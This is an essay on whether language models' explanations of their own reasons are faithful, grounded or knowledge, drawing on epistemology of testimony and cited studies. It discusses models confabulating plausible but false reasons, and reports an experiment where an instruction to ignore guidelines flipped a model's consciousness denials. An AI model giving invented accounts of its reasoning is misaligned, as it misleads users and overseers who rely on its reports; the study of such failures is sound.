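# Trusting what AI systems say about their own reasons

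## What a report of reasons is and what can go wrong with it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and people now ask such programs about medicine, law and much else. If asked why it gave an answer, the program will usually produce a reason. This is a self-report of reasons, meaning a system's statement about why it gave an answer or took an action. Whether anyone should believe it depends partly on philosophical questions about what it takes to know something and when a hearer may take a speaker's word, and partly on how these programs work.

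Suppose a model assesses patients for heart disease. One profile describes a man between 40 and 50 with normal blood pressure, normal cholesterol, chest pain that doctors would not class as angina, and a flat ST segment (a feature of the heart's electrical trace). The model answers that he does not have heart disease. In a separate conversation, it receives an identical profile except that the man is between 60 and 70, and it answers that he does. His doctor asks why. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its study of models' explanations with this pair of patients.

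Since nothing else changed, the difference must be due to either age or chance. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a careful doctor would run each profile several times before concluding that age was responsible. If the pattern holds, she has learned something about the model without asking it to explain itself. It is less obvious what the model's own explanation could add, partly because "why" combines several questions.

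### Three questions in one "why"

The doctor may want to know what caused the answer, including which features of the profile led to a "yes" and through which steps of computation. She may want to know what consideration, if any, the model treated as its reason. Or she may want to know what would justify the answer, which depends on whether a man of 65 with these results is more likely to have heart disease than a man of 45 with the same results.

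Philosophers draw similar distinctions between people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. It adds that some reasons explain an action without favouring or motivating it. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then cites child obesity at a press conference, she gives a good reason for the tax but misreports her motivating reason.

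Causes and motivating reasons also differ, though the difference is harder to see. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical study of what AI systems mean by their outputs, John punches Peter. John's motivating reason is that Peter betrayed him, but the punch is explained by John's knowledge of the betrayal, since he would not have punched Peter over a betrayal he had never heard of. The book asks which kind of reason explainable AI should take as its pattern, and leaves open how a system that presumably lacks mental states could have reasons at all. A cold room causes a thermostat to switch on the heating, but nobody supposes that the cold is the thermostat's reason. Similarly, comparing the patients' profiles shows that age was among the causes, but not whether the model treated age as a reason in any richer sense.

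An accurate report of why a model gave an answer also doesn't show that the answer is correct. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an accurate explanation describes what a model relies on, while the justification for believing its outputs comes from how well they have matched the world. Suppose the model correctly reports that age was the deciding factor. The doctor still has to find out how accurate its predictions for older men have been. Even if they have been accurate, she won't have learned how age damages a heart. The paper's thesis is that no combination of explanation and track record provides an understanding of the phenomenon itself.

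### What a model produces its reports from

Several sorts of text pass for self-reports. They differ in when the model writes them and in what it has to go on.

A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. It therefore computes the working from the profile and the question, and the answer from both of those and the working. If the working includes a remark that risk rises steeply after 60, that remark is an input to the answer and may have helped to cause it. The remark may also have had no effect, if the model would have given the same answer without it. Working is arguably not a report until somebody reads it as one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists whether such traces reflect a model's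 inner states among the questions researchers have asked.

An after-the-fact explanation is a reason the model states when someone asks about an answer it has already given. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that anyone with an ordinary chat window can get one by asking a follow-up question. The model composes the explanation from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the profile, its answer and the doctor's question. The program also keeps or recomputes the internal states that arose while it processed the profile, so it may still have information about how the answer came about. But the model need not use that information, and a person given only those three texts could write an explanation that reads just as well.

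A general self-description describes how the system works overall, for instance that it weighs all the risk factors together. The model draws it mostly from training and would probably word it the same way whichever patient the doctor had asked about.

Evidence about one kind of report does not automatically apply to another. A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, but an explanation written after the answer cannot. Mayne and colleagues therefore test the explanations that models write for users and repeat the tests separately on chains of thought.

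### How training shapes an explanation

Developers usually build a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. In the second stage, developers tune the model towards replies that people prefer. Human raters, or another model that imitates their ratings, score alternative replies, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

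The text in the first stage includes many passages in which people explain why they suspect heart disease, citing age, chest pain and cholesterol. The model learns what such explanations look like because it is scored on predicting the writer's next words. Those words describe a patient or the writer's own thinking, never the model's computation. During tuning, a rater sees the patient's profile, the model's answer and its explanation. She can judge whether the explanation is clear and medically sensible, but she can't see the computation, so she may give a sensible but invented explanation the same score as a true one.

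In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) remarks that models are trained on text full of people introspecting, which gives them a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. Barez and colleagues add that rewarding helpful replies can favour convincing confabulation, a made-up account presented as fact. One of their examples is a model that has memorised an answer and, when a user asks, supplies a line of reasoning it never went through.

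The reports can still be true. Ordinary training can produce true reports even though it doesn't check them for accuracy, and developers can add training that does. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which such training made reports more accurate. But fluency and good sense are not evidence that an explanation is true of the model, because ordinary training would produce both whether or not the explanation was true.

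Older systems had a more reliable way to explain their reasons. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, worked by explicit rules. Programs of that kind can display the rule they have just executed, so the explanation comes from the same code as the diagnosis. But nobody wrote down the rules a language model uses to get from a patient's age to a "yes", and neither users nor developers can simply read them off its parameters.

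### Faithful and grounded reports

A report is faithful if it names the factors that determined the behaviour. This usage goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguished plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction and their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

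Researchers cannot observe the reasoning directly, so they measure something that should accompany it, and the word's meaning begins to shift. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things, so their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

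For Mayne and colleagues, a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. That property is useful, but an explanation can have it and still be false. If the profiles also recorded whether a patient had retired, the model might report that it used retirement when it had used age. Retired people are mostly older, so an observer who believed this false report would still predict the model's answers rather well. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction does not by itself confirm that an explanation encodes the true criteria, and they run a further comparison to address this.

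*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a separate difficulty. Explanations compress, and one that leaves out a factor may be incomplete without being untrue. Say the model explains its answer about the older man by citing his flat ST segment. The younger man had one as well, so it cannot account for the difference between the two answers. Yet it may have contributed to the "yes", if an older man with a normal trace would have received a "no". The report fails a standard that demands every influential factor and passes one that demands only that the factors it names be real. So a claim that some model's explanations are or are not faithful means little until one knows which standard the experimenters applied. (The doctor who wants to know whether the model leans on age has been badly served on either standard.)

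A report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, however that match came about. It is grounded if the internal cause of the behaviour also produced the report. Under Lindsey's definition, if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. An accurate report can still be ungrounded, as when a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, after the standard design for such programs, simply because its training taught it the phrase. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's definition. Experimenters can test for grounding by altering an internal state and observing what happens to the report.

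If the doctor puts both patients into one conversation and asks why the answers differ, the model can compare the profiles, find that only the age has changed, and name age. Its report can look grounded, and it is true not just by luck, but the model reached it as the doctor did, by reading. Lindsey does not count this as introspection because the internal state must influence the report without going through the model's own outputs. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection between state and report but sets a lower bar. It accepts a case in which a model infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters its choice of words. For a doctor who only wants the truth about age, how the model reached its answer matters little as long as both patients are in the conversation. When she asks about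 one patient alone, the model has no second profile to compare.

### When a true report looks like knowledge

So return to the older man in his own conversation, and assume that repeated tests have shown that his age tipped the answer.

The model might reply that his chest pain decided the answer. That would satisfy most readers, since doctors do ask about chest pain. But it is false, because the answer reverses when his age is changed and stays the same when the pain is described differently.

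A model might correctly say that a patient's age decided its answer about heart disease, but only by luck. Medical writing connects age with heart disease so often that a model could name age for any older patient, however it reached its answer. It would have given the same explanation if cholesterol had decided the answer, so the explanation matches the model's behaviour without depending on what caused it.

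In the remaining case, the processing that registered the man's age and led the model to answer "yes" also led it to name age in its explanation. If cholesterol had led to the "yes" instead, the explanation would have named cholesterol. The doctor cannot tell this reply from one that is correct by luck, because the two can be identical.

Philosophers have long worried about a similar difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no particular reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he still did not know that it would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* collects similar statements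 from Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain.

A justified belief can still be true by luck. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined people looking for water on a hot day who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. They had grounds for their belief, but it was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and no revised definition of knowledge has won wide acceptance since. Most philosophers in the dispute agree that knowing something requires at least a true belief that is not true by accident. Whether language models have beliefs is also disputed, so for now we can treat a model's report as a stand-in for a belief.

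The reply about chest pain isn't knowledge, since nobody can know a falsehood. The lucky reply about age is harder to rule out than William's coin. Suppose age does decide most of the model's answers about older men. Then a habit of naming age will yield mostly true reports, and philosophers called process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process behind it tends to yield truths. The habit might meet their standard. But the model would still be like Dharmottara's travellers, who had decent grounds for a belief that was true for unrelated reasons. Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. His condition is one candidate among several, but the habit clearly fails it, because the model would still name age when something else had decided the answer. Those are the cases a doctor most needs to hear about.

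Of the three replies, only the grounded one looks like knowledge, because it would have changed with the facts. An example of Alvin Goldman's complicates this. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to be looking at the one real barn when he thinks "there is a barn". The real barn caused his belief, much as the real cause of an answer produces a grounded report, but it still seems wrong to say that he knows. If most of a model's explanations are inventions and this one is grounded, the doctor who believes it is in much the same position as Henry, since she would have believed the inventions just as readily.

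## Whether a machine's statement about itself can be testimony

The doctor who cannot tell a grounded report from an invented one may still be able to take the model's word about its reasons. She already learns a great deal by believing patients about pains she can't feel and colleagues about scans she hasn't seen. Whether she can learn from the model in the same way depends partly on what a speaker must be like for anyone to take its word.

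A person who testifies vouches for what she states. Richard Moran describes this as giving a "guarantee" of its truth, a phrase the philosopher Sanford Goldberg adopts. Hearers can also learn from speech without accepting any guarantee. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a woman sings in a soprano voice that she has a soprano voice. A listener who knows what sopranos sound like can tell from the sound that this is true, and he would have learned it even if she had sung about the weather.

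Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from sources of information, from which people can learn things. Miranda Fricker later used the distinction in her work on unjust treatment of speakers. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, explains it by how people treat each one. They check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but not whether it is honest. They can challenge an informant, ask her to take something back, or blame her for being evasive. One person can be both. A patient who wheezes while insisting that he breathes normally is a poor informant, but his wheezing is still excellent evidence about his breathing.

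Craig also asked what makes a good informant. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, take from his account that a good informant needs both competence and some detectable sign by which the inquirer can judge whether to rely on the informant. The doctor has no such sign if the model's true explanations read just like its invented ones.

### Whether language models can assert

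Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that present AI systems have no intentions and concludes that they cannot literally testify. A defender of AI testimony can answer that a model's output informs people just as an assertion does, whether or not we call it testimony. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to block this answer by arguing that outputs and assertions convey knowledge in different ways.

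Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for speech whose function is to pass on knowledge directly, as part of a shared inquiry. The argument starts from Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, on which each party to a conversation contributes what its accepted purpose requires at that point. A speaker who follows the principle is disposed to consider the hearer's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. Conversation succeeds only if both sides do their part, so a hearer who receives this respect ought to return it rather than take advantage of the speaker's effort. Someone who walks away while a person is in mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a model is producing its answer owes nothing. Almotahari infers that people do not owe models discursive respect, and therefore that models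 have none for people. Assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively, and cooperative speech requires discursive respect, so on this argument present models cannot assert.

Almotahari argues that a model could not have a substitute for respect that serves the same purpose without the human associations, because anything that served that purpose would create the same obligation, and no model creates one. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument. Discursive respect is supposed to explain both why the hearer ends up with the truth and why she owes the speaker something in return. Almotahari suggests that the obligation depends on the speaker being vulnerable to slights. But the hearer ends up with the truth because the speaker's words are responsive to the facts and to her question, and it is hard to see why a speaker must be open to insult for that. Almotahari does allow that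 models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, so the conclusion is about how models inform people, not whether they can.

In 2020, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller used the example of an airport loudspeaker to argue that AI can make assertions. If an employee's announcement of a gate change is an assertion, they argued, then so is a computer's announcement over the same loudspeaker, since it serves the same purpose and passengers learn the gate in the same way. Almotahari answers that the employee's announcement works through cooperation, unless she is performing the task mindlessly, and the computer's does not. For gate changes, Freiman and Miller seem to have the stronger argument, because passengers rely on the airport and few of them care who or what is speaking.

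However, the example works because an airport is responsible for the announcement. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss proxy assertions, which a system produces on behalf of people. A hospital can tell visitors its opening hours through a chatbot, since it knows the hours and can answer for a mistake. It can't vouch in this way for a model's statement that a patient's age decided the diagnosis, because neither the hospital nor the developer knows whether this is true unless somebody has run the comparisons.

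Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for an entity to make assertions of its own. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. They hold that a model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, but that tuning for correctness may enable a model to meet it. This helps more with medical claims than with a model's explanations of itself, because raters can check a medical claim against the literature but have no such check on the explanations. Ordinary tuning therefore gives the explanations the function of satisfying raters rather than of describing what happened. Users can sanction a model by giving a reply a bad rating, which the developer may use to adjust a later model, but it is doubtful whether this holds the model to account or merely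 repairs it.

### Taking a speaker's word

Even if a model can assert things, or do something close enough, the doctor still needs to know when she may believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists among the central questions whether testimony is a basic source of justification or whether its authority reduces to that of perception, memory and inference. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think it does, so they require a hearer to have evidence, independent of the speaker's word, that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists think a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has reason to doubt it. Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* states their claim as the view that some beliefs based on testimony have a positive standing that memory and induction did not give them.

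To trust the model's explanations, a reductionist doctor needs a track record for the explanations themselves. A thousand correct diagnoses are evidence only about its diagnoses. She needs cases in which somebody has established what decided the model's answer and compared that with what the model reported.

Reductionists can say that hearers usually have some background knowledge for judging what other people tell them. Psychologists find that people are poor at telling from behaviour whether a speaker is lying, but hearers do a good deal of their screening with everyday knowledge of who is likely to know what and who has a motive to deceive. That knowledge is about people and may mislead when applied to a model. Karnatak and colleagues point to research in which users took fluent, confident presentation as a mark of credibility even where it did not reflect accuracy. When a patient explains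 clearly and without hesitation why he skipped his tablets, his account usually has some basis in fact, but a model can give an equally clear account without any such basis.

Reductionism and default trust lead to nearly the same advice for the doctor about a model's explanations of itself. The reductionist says she needs evidence that such explanations are reliable before she relies on them. On the default-trust view, she can begin without a track record unless she has a good reason for doubt, but the way developers train models already gives her one. That reason applies to every explanation the model gives about itself, so on this view too she needs some evidence of reliability first.

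The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* treats it as an open question whether a speaker must know what she is talking about, and whether she must be reliable. In Lackey's best-known case, a creationist teaches evolutionary theory accurately, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge of it though she doesn't believe it. If so, a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself prevent people from learning from what it tells them. Critics reply that the teacher's material came originally from someone who did know the theory. The same reply can be made about a model's medical claims, which go back to people who studied hearts, but not about its claim that age decided this patient's diagnosis, because no earlier source knew that.

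Other cases show that a hearer may learn nothing from a true statement, even when the speaker knows it is true. Fred Dretske imagined George, who can recognise a Bordeaux by its taste but also thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux, because he believes Tuscany is in southern France. George drinks a Médoc and correctly tells his friends that it is a Bordeaux. He arguably knows this, since he is confused only about Chianti. But Dretske thought George's friends could not learn it from him, because he would have said the same about a Chianti.

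In Lackey's example of someone who is "almost a liar", the problem is the speaker's motive, whereas George's is confusion. The speaker has good grounds for a true statement, but was so keen for the hearer to believe it that they would have said the same thing without those grounds. Developers could accidentally produce something similar. If the patients' profiles included postcodes and raters preferred explanations that cite clinical facts, the model might name age both for a man whose age tipped the answer and for another whose postcode did. The first man's explanation would be true, but it wouldn't help his doctor find out whether his postcode was responsible.

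### Two conditions on a self-report

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, turns such worries into testable conditions. The reference condition requires that "I" in a first-person report refer to the system producing the report. The causation condition requires that the reported state help produce the report. Šekrst illustrates causation with a recording. Someone who says that it is raining gives her hearer a reason to believe it, because the weather is part of why she spoke, but a recording of the same sentence played on another day gives no information about that day's weather.

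She investigated where models' statements about being conscious come from. She used two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training text and checkpoints (versions saved during training). Pythia was trained on text gathered before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's training text includes some. She gave the same forty items to 66 checkpoints from the first stage of training, and to OLMo 2 after each of three later stages that turn it into an assistant, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted stock phrases in the training text.

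Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model contained a first-person statement by an AI, and after inspecting them she judged all 62 accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, the model usually continued as a human character would. On her account, these models fail the reference condition because their "I" never refers to the machine.

The finished OLMo 2 assistant does speak as an AI, and Šekrst doesn't dispute that its "I" may refer to the system. But what it says depends heavily on how it is asked. When she asked directly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 samples. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When she asked for a one-word answer without hedging, which doesn't hint at either answer, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When she removed the hidden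 markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent.

Šekrst's counts suggest where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to tune OLMo 2. The people who later chose between alternative replies could not have caught a false denial. Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown that the causation condition is met, which is a weaker claim than saying that the reports depend on no internal state.

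The models were small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst says that her data settle nothing about the far larger systems in commercial use. A report can also meet her causation condition but fail the test she proposes for it. That test, in effect Lindsey's test for a grounded report, is whether the report would have changed if the state had. Lackey's near-liar fails it because, although what she saw played a part in her speaking, she would have said the same thing without it. The doctor needs a report that passes the test, because she wants to separate patients whose age decided the answer from patients whose age did not.

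Of this evidence, the phrase counts apply least to what a model says about its reasons. A denial of consciousness is close to a fixed formula, and one can count how often developers exposed the model to it. But an explanation of a diagnosis varies with the patient, so similar wording in the training text would not show that the model had merely repeated it.

An assistant that says "I went by his age" is presumably referring to itself, but its statement is also about the particular computation that produced its answer. That computation may not exist. A doctor could paste in a colleague's diagnosis, formatted as the model's own earlier reply, and ask for the reason behind it. If the model explains that diagnosis as readily as it explains its own, it is describing a computation it never performed.

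Causation becomes easier to investigate. Šekrst demands that researchers identify the reported state independently, by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and then change it while leaving the prompt alone. With consciousness nobody knows how to pick out the state. With reasons, a researcher can first establish from behaviour that age decides a model's answers. Changing the patient's age won't complete the test, though, because it also changes the text from which the model writes its explanation. It would be better to tune one copy of the model to go by age and another to go by cholesterol, and then give both copies the same profile. If their explanations differ in the right way, the difference can't come from the prompt. (Lindsey's experiments, which alter internal states directly, are for Šekrst a genuine but unreliable example of a report that depends on a state.)

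Her requirement that a report stay stable under rewording also gives the doctor a test. She can ask the model why it gave the answer, then ask again in a fresh conversation after remarking that cholesterol obviously decided it. If the model agrees when cholesterol made no difference to the answer, it is following her cue.

### Whether people apply a double standard

Petruzella thinks that people are inconsistent about which AI statements they accept as testimony. In ordinary conversation they treat a model's claims about history or law as testimony, disputing the claims, accepting retractions and getting annoyed at evasions. If the same model says that it finds a problem interesting, they set the claim aside without evaluating it. Petruzella compares this with what Fricker called testimonial injustice, in which a prejudiced hearer discounts a speaker because of the group she belongs to. The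 comparison covers only the structure of the judgement and does not imply that models are wronged. Petruzella asks people to evaluate what models say about their inner states by the usual procedures, not necessarily to believe it. The evidence that people have this habit is informal. It consists of behaviour that readers are expected to recognise in themselves and the way companies design their products.

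The obvious defence of trusting a model's statements of fact but not its statements about itself is that the two have different origins. Historians learned about the Battle of Hastings by methods that mostly work, and the model's statements about the battle derive from their writing in its training text. Its statements about its inner states have no such connection to those states, because the training text describes human inner lives. Petruzella calls this the strongest objection and grants that it has real force, but offers several replies. Outsiders can't audit the connection between human feelings and reports of them either. People trust AI statements of fact because they can check them, not because they have traced where the statements came from. And anyone who raises the objection should say what connection would be adequate for a machine, since otherwise no evidence could ever change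 the verdict.

These replies were written for claims about feelings and experience. The comparison with human feelings is weaker for claims about reasons, because people other than the speaker can investigate whether age decided an answer. The point about checking is stronger, because the doctor can rerun the profile with a different age. But Petruzella also suggests that if training contaminates statements about inner states, it must contaminate statements about Hastings equally. That seems wrong, because what people wrote about Hastings was based on evidence about it, while nobody who wrote the training text had evidence about how this model would handle this patient. This difference justifies starting with less trust in the model's explanation than in its statements about history, as Petruzella partly concedes, but it doesn't justify dismissing the explanation unexamined when the doctor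 can test it.

In practice, people may trust a model's stated reasons too readily. Petruzella notes that people already take some self-reports seriously, such as a model's statement that it is uncertain or has no access to current information. A stated reason such as "I went by his age" sounds similar. A doctor who has found the model dependable on questions about the heart may also trust its account of itself, without noticing that this is a different subject.

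Petruzella's rule that affirmations and denials deserve equal scrutiny applies here, because training can produce a reassuring denial like "I did not take his postcode into account" as easily as the opposite statement. Šekrst also treats the two alike, but she would exclude both affirmations and denials of consciousness as evidence about the system's inner states, arguing that readers inevitably take them for genuine reports. Exclusion makes sense when nobody can check the claim, but a report about reasons need not be excluded if someone has measured its accuracy.

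### Reading the report as one reads an instrument

If an AI system's explanation isn't testimony, the doctor may still be able to use it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe and connects them with the epistemology of scientific instruments. Someone can converse with a device as if it were a speaker and still treat its output as an instrument reading. Bell similarly proposes to model AI systems as if they were testifiers, using human vocabulary within the model but not to describe the systems literally. How useful such a model is depends on how far the system resembles a human speaker in the respects that matter to the question. Here that would include having some access to its own reasons, and nobody should assume that access in the model before testing for it.

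An instrument's track record is what justifies relying on it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) base trust in AI systems on qualities such as demonstrated competence and falsifiability. They hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. By this standard, trusting a system's explanations requires the kind of track record a reductionist would ask for.

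A model's reports about its reasons can be mostly correct and still be uninformative. Suppose tests on 100 patients show that age decided the model's answer in 80 cases and cholesterol in 20. A model that names age every time is right in 80 per cent of cases, but its reports don't help a doctor tell which patients' answers depended on age and which on cholesterol. A second model names age for 72 of the 80 and for 4 of the 20, and otherwise names cholesterol. It is right in 88 per cent of cases, only slightly more often. But when it names age, age was decisive in 72 cases out of 76, or about 95 per cent, and when it names cholesterol, cholesterol was decisive in 16 out of 24. The doctor can therefore learn something from the second model's report about a new patient without repeating the tests for that patient.

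Such figures hold only under conditions like those of the tests. The doctor would need new ones if the developer replaced the model or if she started seeing a different sort of patient. She would also have to ask questions the way the testers did, or have them test several ways of asking. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what its user expects, but adding a single instruction turned most of the OLMo assistant's denials into claims.

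## When we may say that a system knows its own reasons

If the model's explanations had a good track record, the doctor could rely on them as she relies on a thermometer, without deciding whether the model knows anything. People usually go further with a colleague, saying that she knows why she changed a prescription and treating her answer differently from a lucky guess. Whether anyone could say that a model knows its own reasons depends partly on what people are doing when they say that someone knows hers.

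### What it takes to call someone a knower

In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (1995) approaches knowledge by asking what one person does in taking another to know something. A person who attributes knowledge ascribes a claim to someone else, ascribes entitlement to that claim (the standing to make it), and endorses the claim herself. These three parts correspond to belief, justification and truth in the traditional analysis, except that for Brandom, to call somebody's claim true is to make the same claim oneself.

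He imagines a person in a darkened room who seems to see a candle ten feet away. An onlooker knows there is a mirror five feet in front of her and no candle behind it. The onlooker may think she has every right to her belief, but he can't say she knows the candle is there, because he doesn't believe it is.

If the doctor says the model knows that age decided its answer about the older man, she is also committing herself to the claim that age decided it. So she can't use the attribution to find out whether it did. She needs grounds for believing that it did, though the model's reliability may supply them. Brandom treats relying on a speaker as accepting an inference, for example that if this person comes to believe, in a darkened room, that there is a lighted candle, then there probably is one. In relying on the model, the doctor would accept that if it names age when she asks about a patient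 of this kind, then age probably decided the answer.

Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom builds on, held that a knower must be able to cite her own reliability. Brandom thinks it is enough if the person crediting her with knowledge can cite it. On his view, the model need not be able to assess its own explanations, provided that somebody else has assessed them.

It is hard to say whether the model is making a claim at all. A parrot may squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and a toddler may announce that the house is on fire, without either of them claiming anything. The toddler's seven-year-old sister does make a claim with the same words, because she knows that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence for it and that the family would have to leave. A language model is not much like the parrot, since it can usually work out, if the doctor asks, that a younger man with the same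 results might have received a different answer if age was the deciding factor. Brandom's account, which long predates such systems, doesn't settle whether producing the right sentences on request amounts to understanding what one has claimed. Someone who thinks it does can go on to ask whether the model is entitled to its claim, while someone who thinks it doesn't has to go back to treating the model's words like an instrument reading.

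### Knowing the answer without knowing why

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec from Aztec fragments by sight, although she can't name any feature she goes by. She distrusts these impressions and reports nothing until she has done microscopic and chemical tests. Her colleagues have followed her work for years and noticed that her first impressions are reliable. When her tests confirm her impression that a fragment is Toltec, they can reasonably say that she knew it was Toltec before she took out her microscope.

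A model could be in the expert's position. Its developer might train it to warn users that it has no insight into its own workings. If outsiders had found its explanations reliable, the warning would not show that it didn't know its reasons. But the expert at least believes that the fragment is Toltec. People with blindsight insist that they can't see, yet they guess shapes and colours better than chance when told to guess. Brandom says they don't know what is in front of them, because they form no belief about it. A model that names age only when the doctor tells it to guess may be more like them than like the expert.

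Brandom's other example is industrial chicken-sexers, who learn to sort newly hatched chicks into males and females without being able to explain how. In the version of the story he has heard, they all believe they do it by sight, but research has shown that they depend on smell. A chicken-sexer can therefore know that a chick is male and be wrong about why he called it male.

A model can know an answer without knowing why it gave that answer, so it could be excellent at diagnosis but hopeless at explaining its diagnoses.

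The chicken-sexer's mistake about himself does no harm while conditions stay the same. But if the hatchery started using a strong disinfectant, he wouldn't expect trouble, because he thinks he is using his eyes. Similarly, a doctor who believes that a model uses chest pain when it really uses postcode won't expect its accuracy to change when her practice takes on patients from another town.

### Why reliability without reasons is the exception

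Brandom accepts that reliability is enough for the pottery expert to know, but he denies that knowledge in general can be defined by reliability alone. He points out that knowledge without reasons is rarer than it looks. An expert who believes she is reliable can cite as a reason that she is inclined to call the fragment Toltec and is usually right. Knowledge without reasons requires someone who is reliable, doesn't believe that she is, and forms a belief about the fragment anyway. Brandom thinks this is irresponsible of her but possible.

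He then asks whether everyone's beliefs could be like this. In such a community, nobody could consider anyone reliable, because considering a speaker reliable gives one a reason to accept what she says. Its members might respond to their surroundings as accurately as good instruments, but they couldn't tell a good indicator from a bad one, and they would draw no conclusions from what they or anyone else reported.

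His stronger argument is about belief. Iron rusts in wet places but not dry ones, and a land mine explodes under anything above a certain weight, but neither has beliefs about damp or weight. He argues that this is because their responses never serve as reasons for anything or call for reasons themselves. A state without such connections to other states isn't a belief, so it can't be knowledge.

By contrast, people could manage with only beliefs they can give reasons for. Children could practise sorting lollipops by colour until adults certified them as reliable. After that, they could say that a lollipop is purple and, if challenged, add that they can tell by looking. So people can know things through reliability alone in particular cases, within a practice where they can mostly give reasons.

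The people who test a model belong to such a practice, as the doctor does, so the model could be one of the exceptions if its explanations count as claims at all. It would be reliable about why it answered but unable to support what it reports, and people who had checked would have certified its reliability. The argument does exclude a system that only responds to its inputs, however accurately, and never treats one response as a reason for another.

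Someone can also have a reason for a belief and still be unreliable. A red sunset gives some reason to expect fine weather, but Brandom hesitates to say that a person who forecasts from sunsets knows it won't rain, even when she is right. A model that defends "I went by his age" by pointing out that age is a major risk factor may be offering a reason of this kind. It is some evidence that the model used age, but the model could offer it for every older patient. (Philosophers who tie justification to the ability to answer challenges would want to hear its next reply as well.)

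### Which cases to count

How reliable someone is depends on the range of cases we count, as the barn façades show. In Brandom's version of Goldman's example, the county has 999 façades and one real barn, so the driver is a very unreliable judge of barns there. If the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, he is reliable across the state. If most apparent barns in the rest of the country are façades, he is unreliable across the country, and if real barns outnumber façades in the world, he is reliable worldwide. If we count only his one look at the real barn, he is right every time.

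All of these descriptions are true of him, and Brandom argues that the physical facts don't make any one of them the correct one. Brandom resolves this by treating each range as a different premise in the attributor's reasoning. The attributor can say without contradiction that "he reports a barn, and he is in this county" is a bad argument for there being a barn and that "he reports a barn, and he is in this state" is a good one, because they are different arguments.

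The attributor is not free to reach whichever verdict she likes, because she can't responsibly leave out something she knows. A passenger who knows which county they are in, for example, should not reason only from the state. The usual practical advice is to use the narrowest group that has enough cases.

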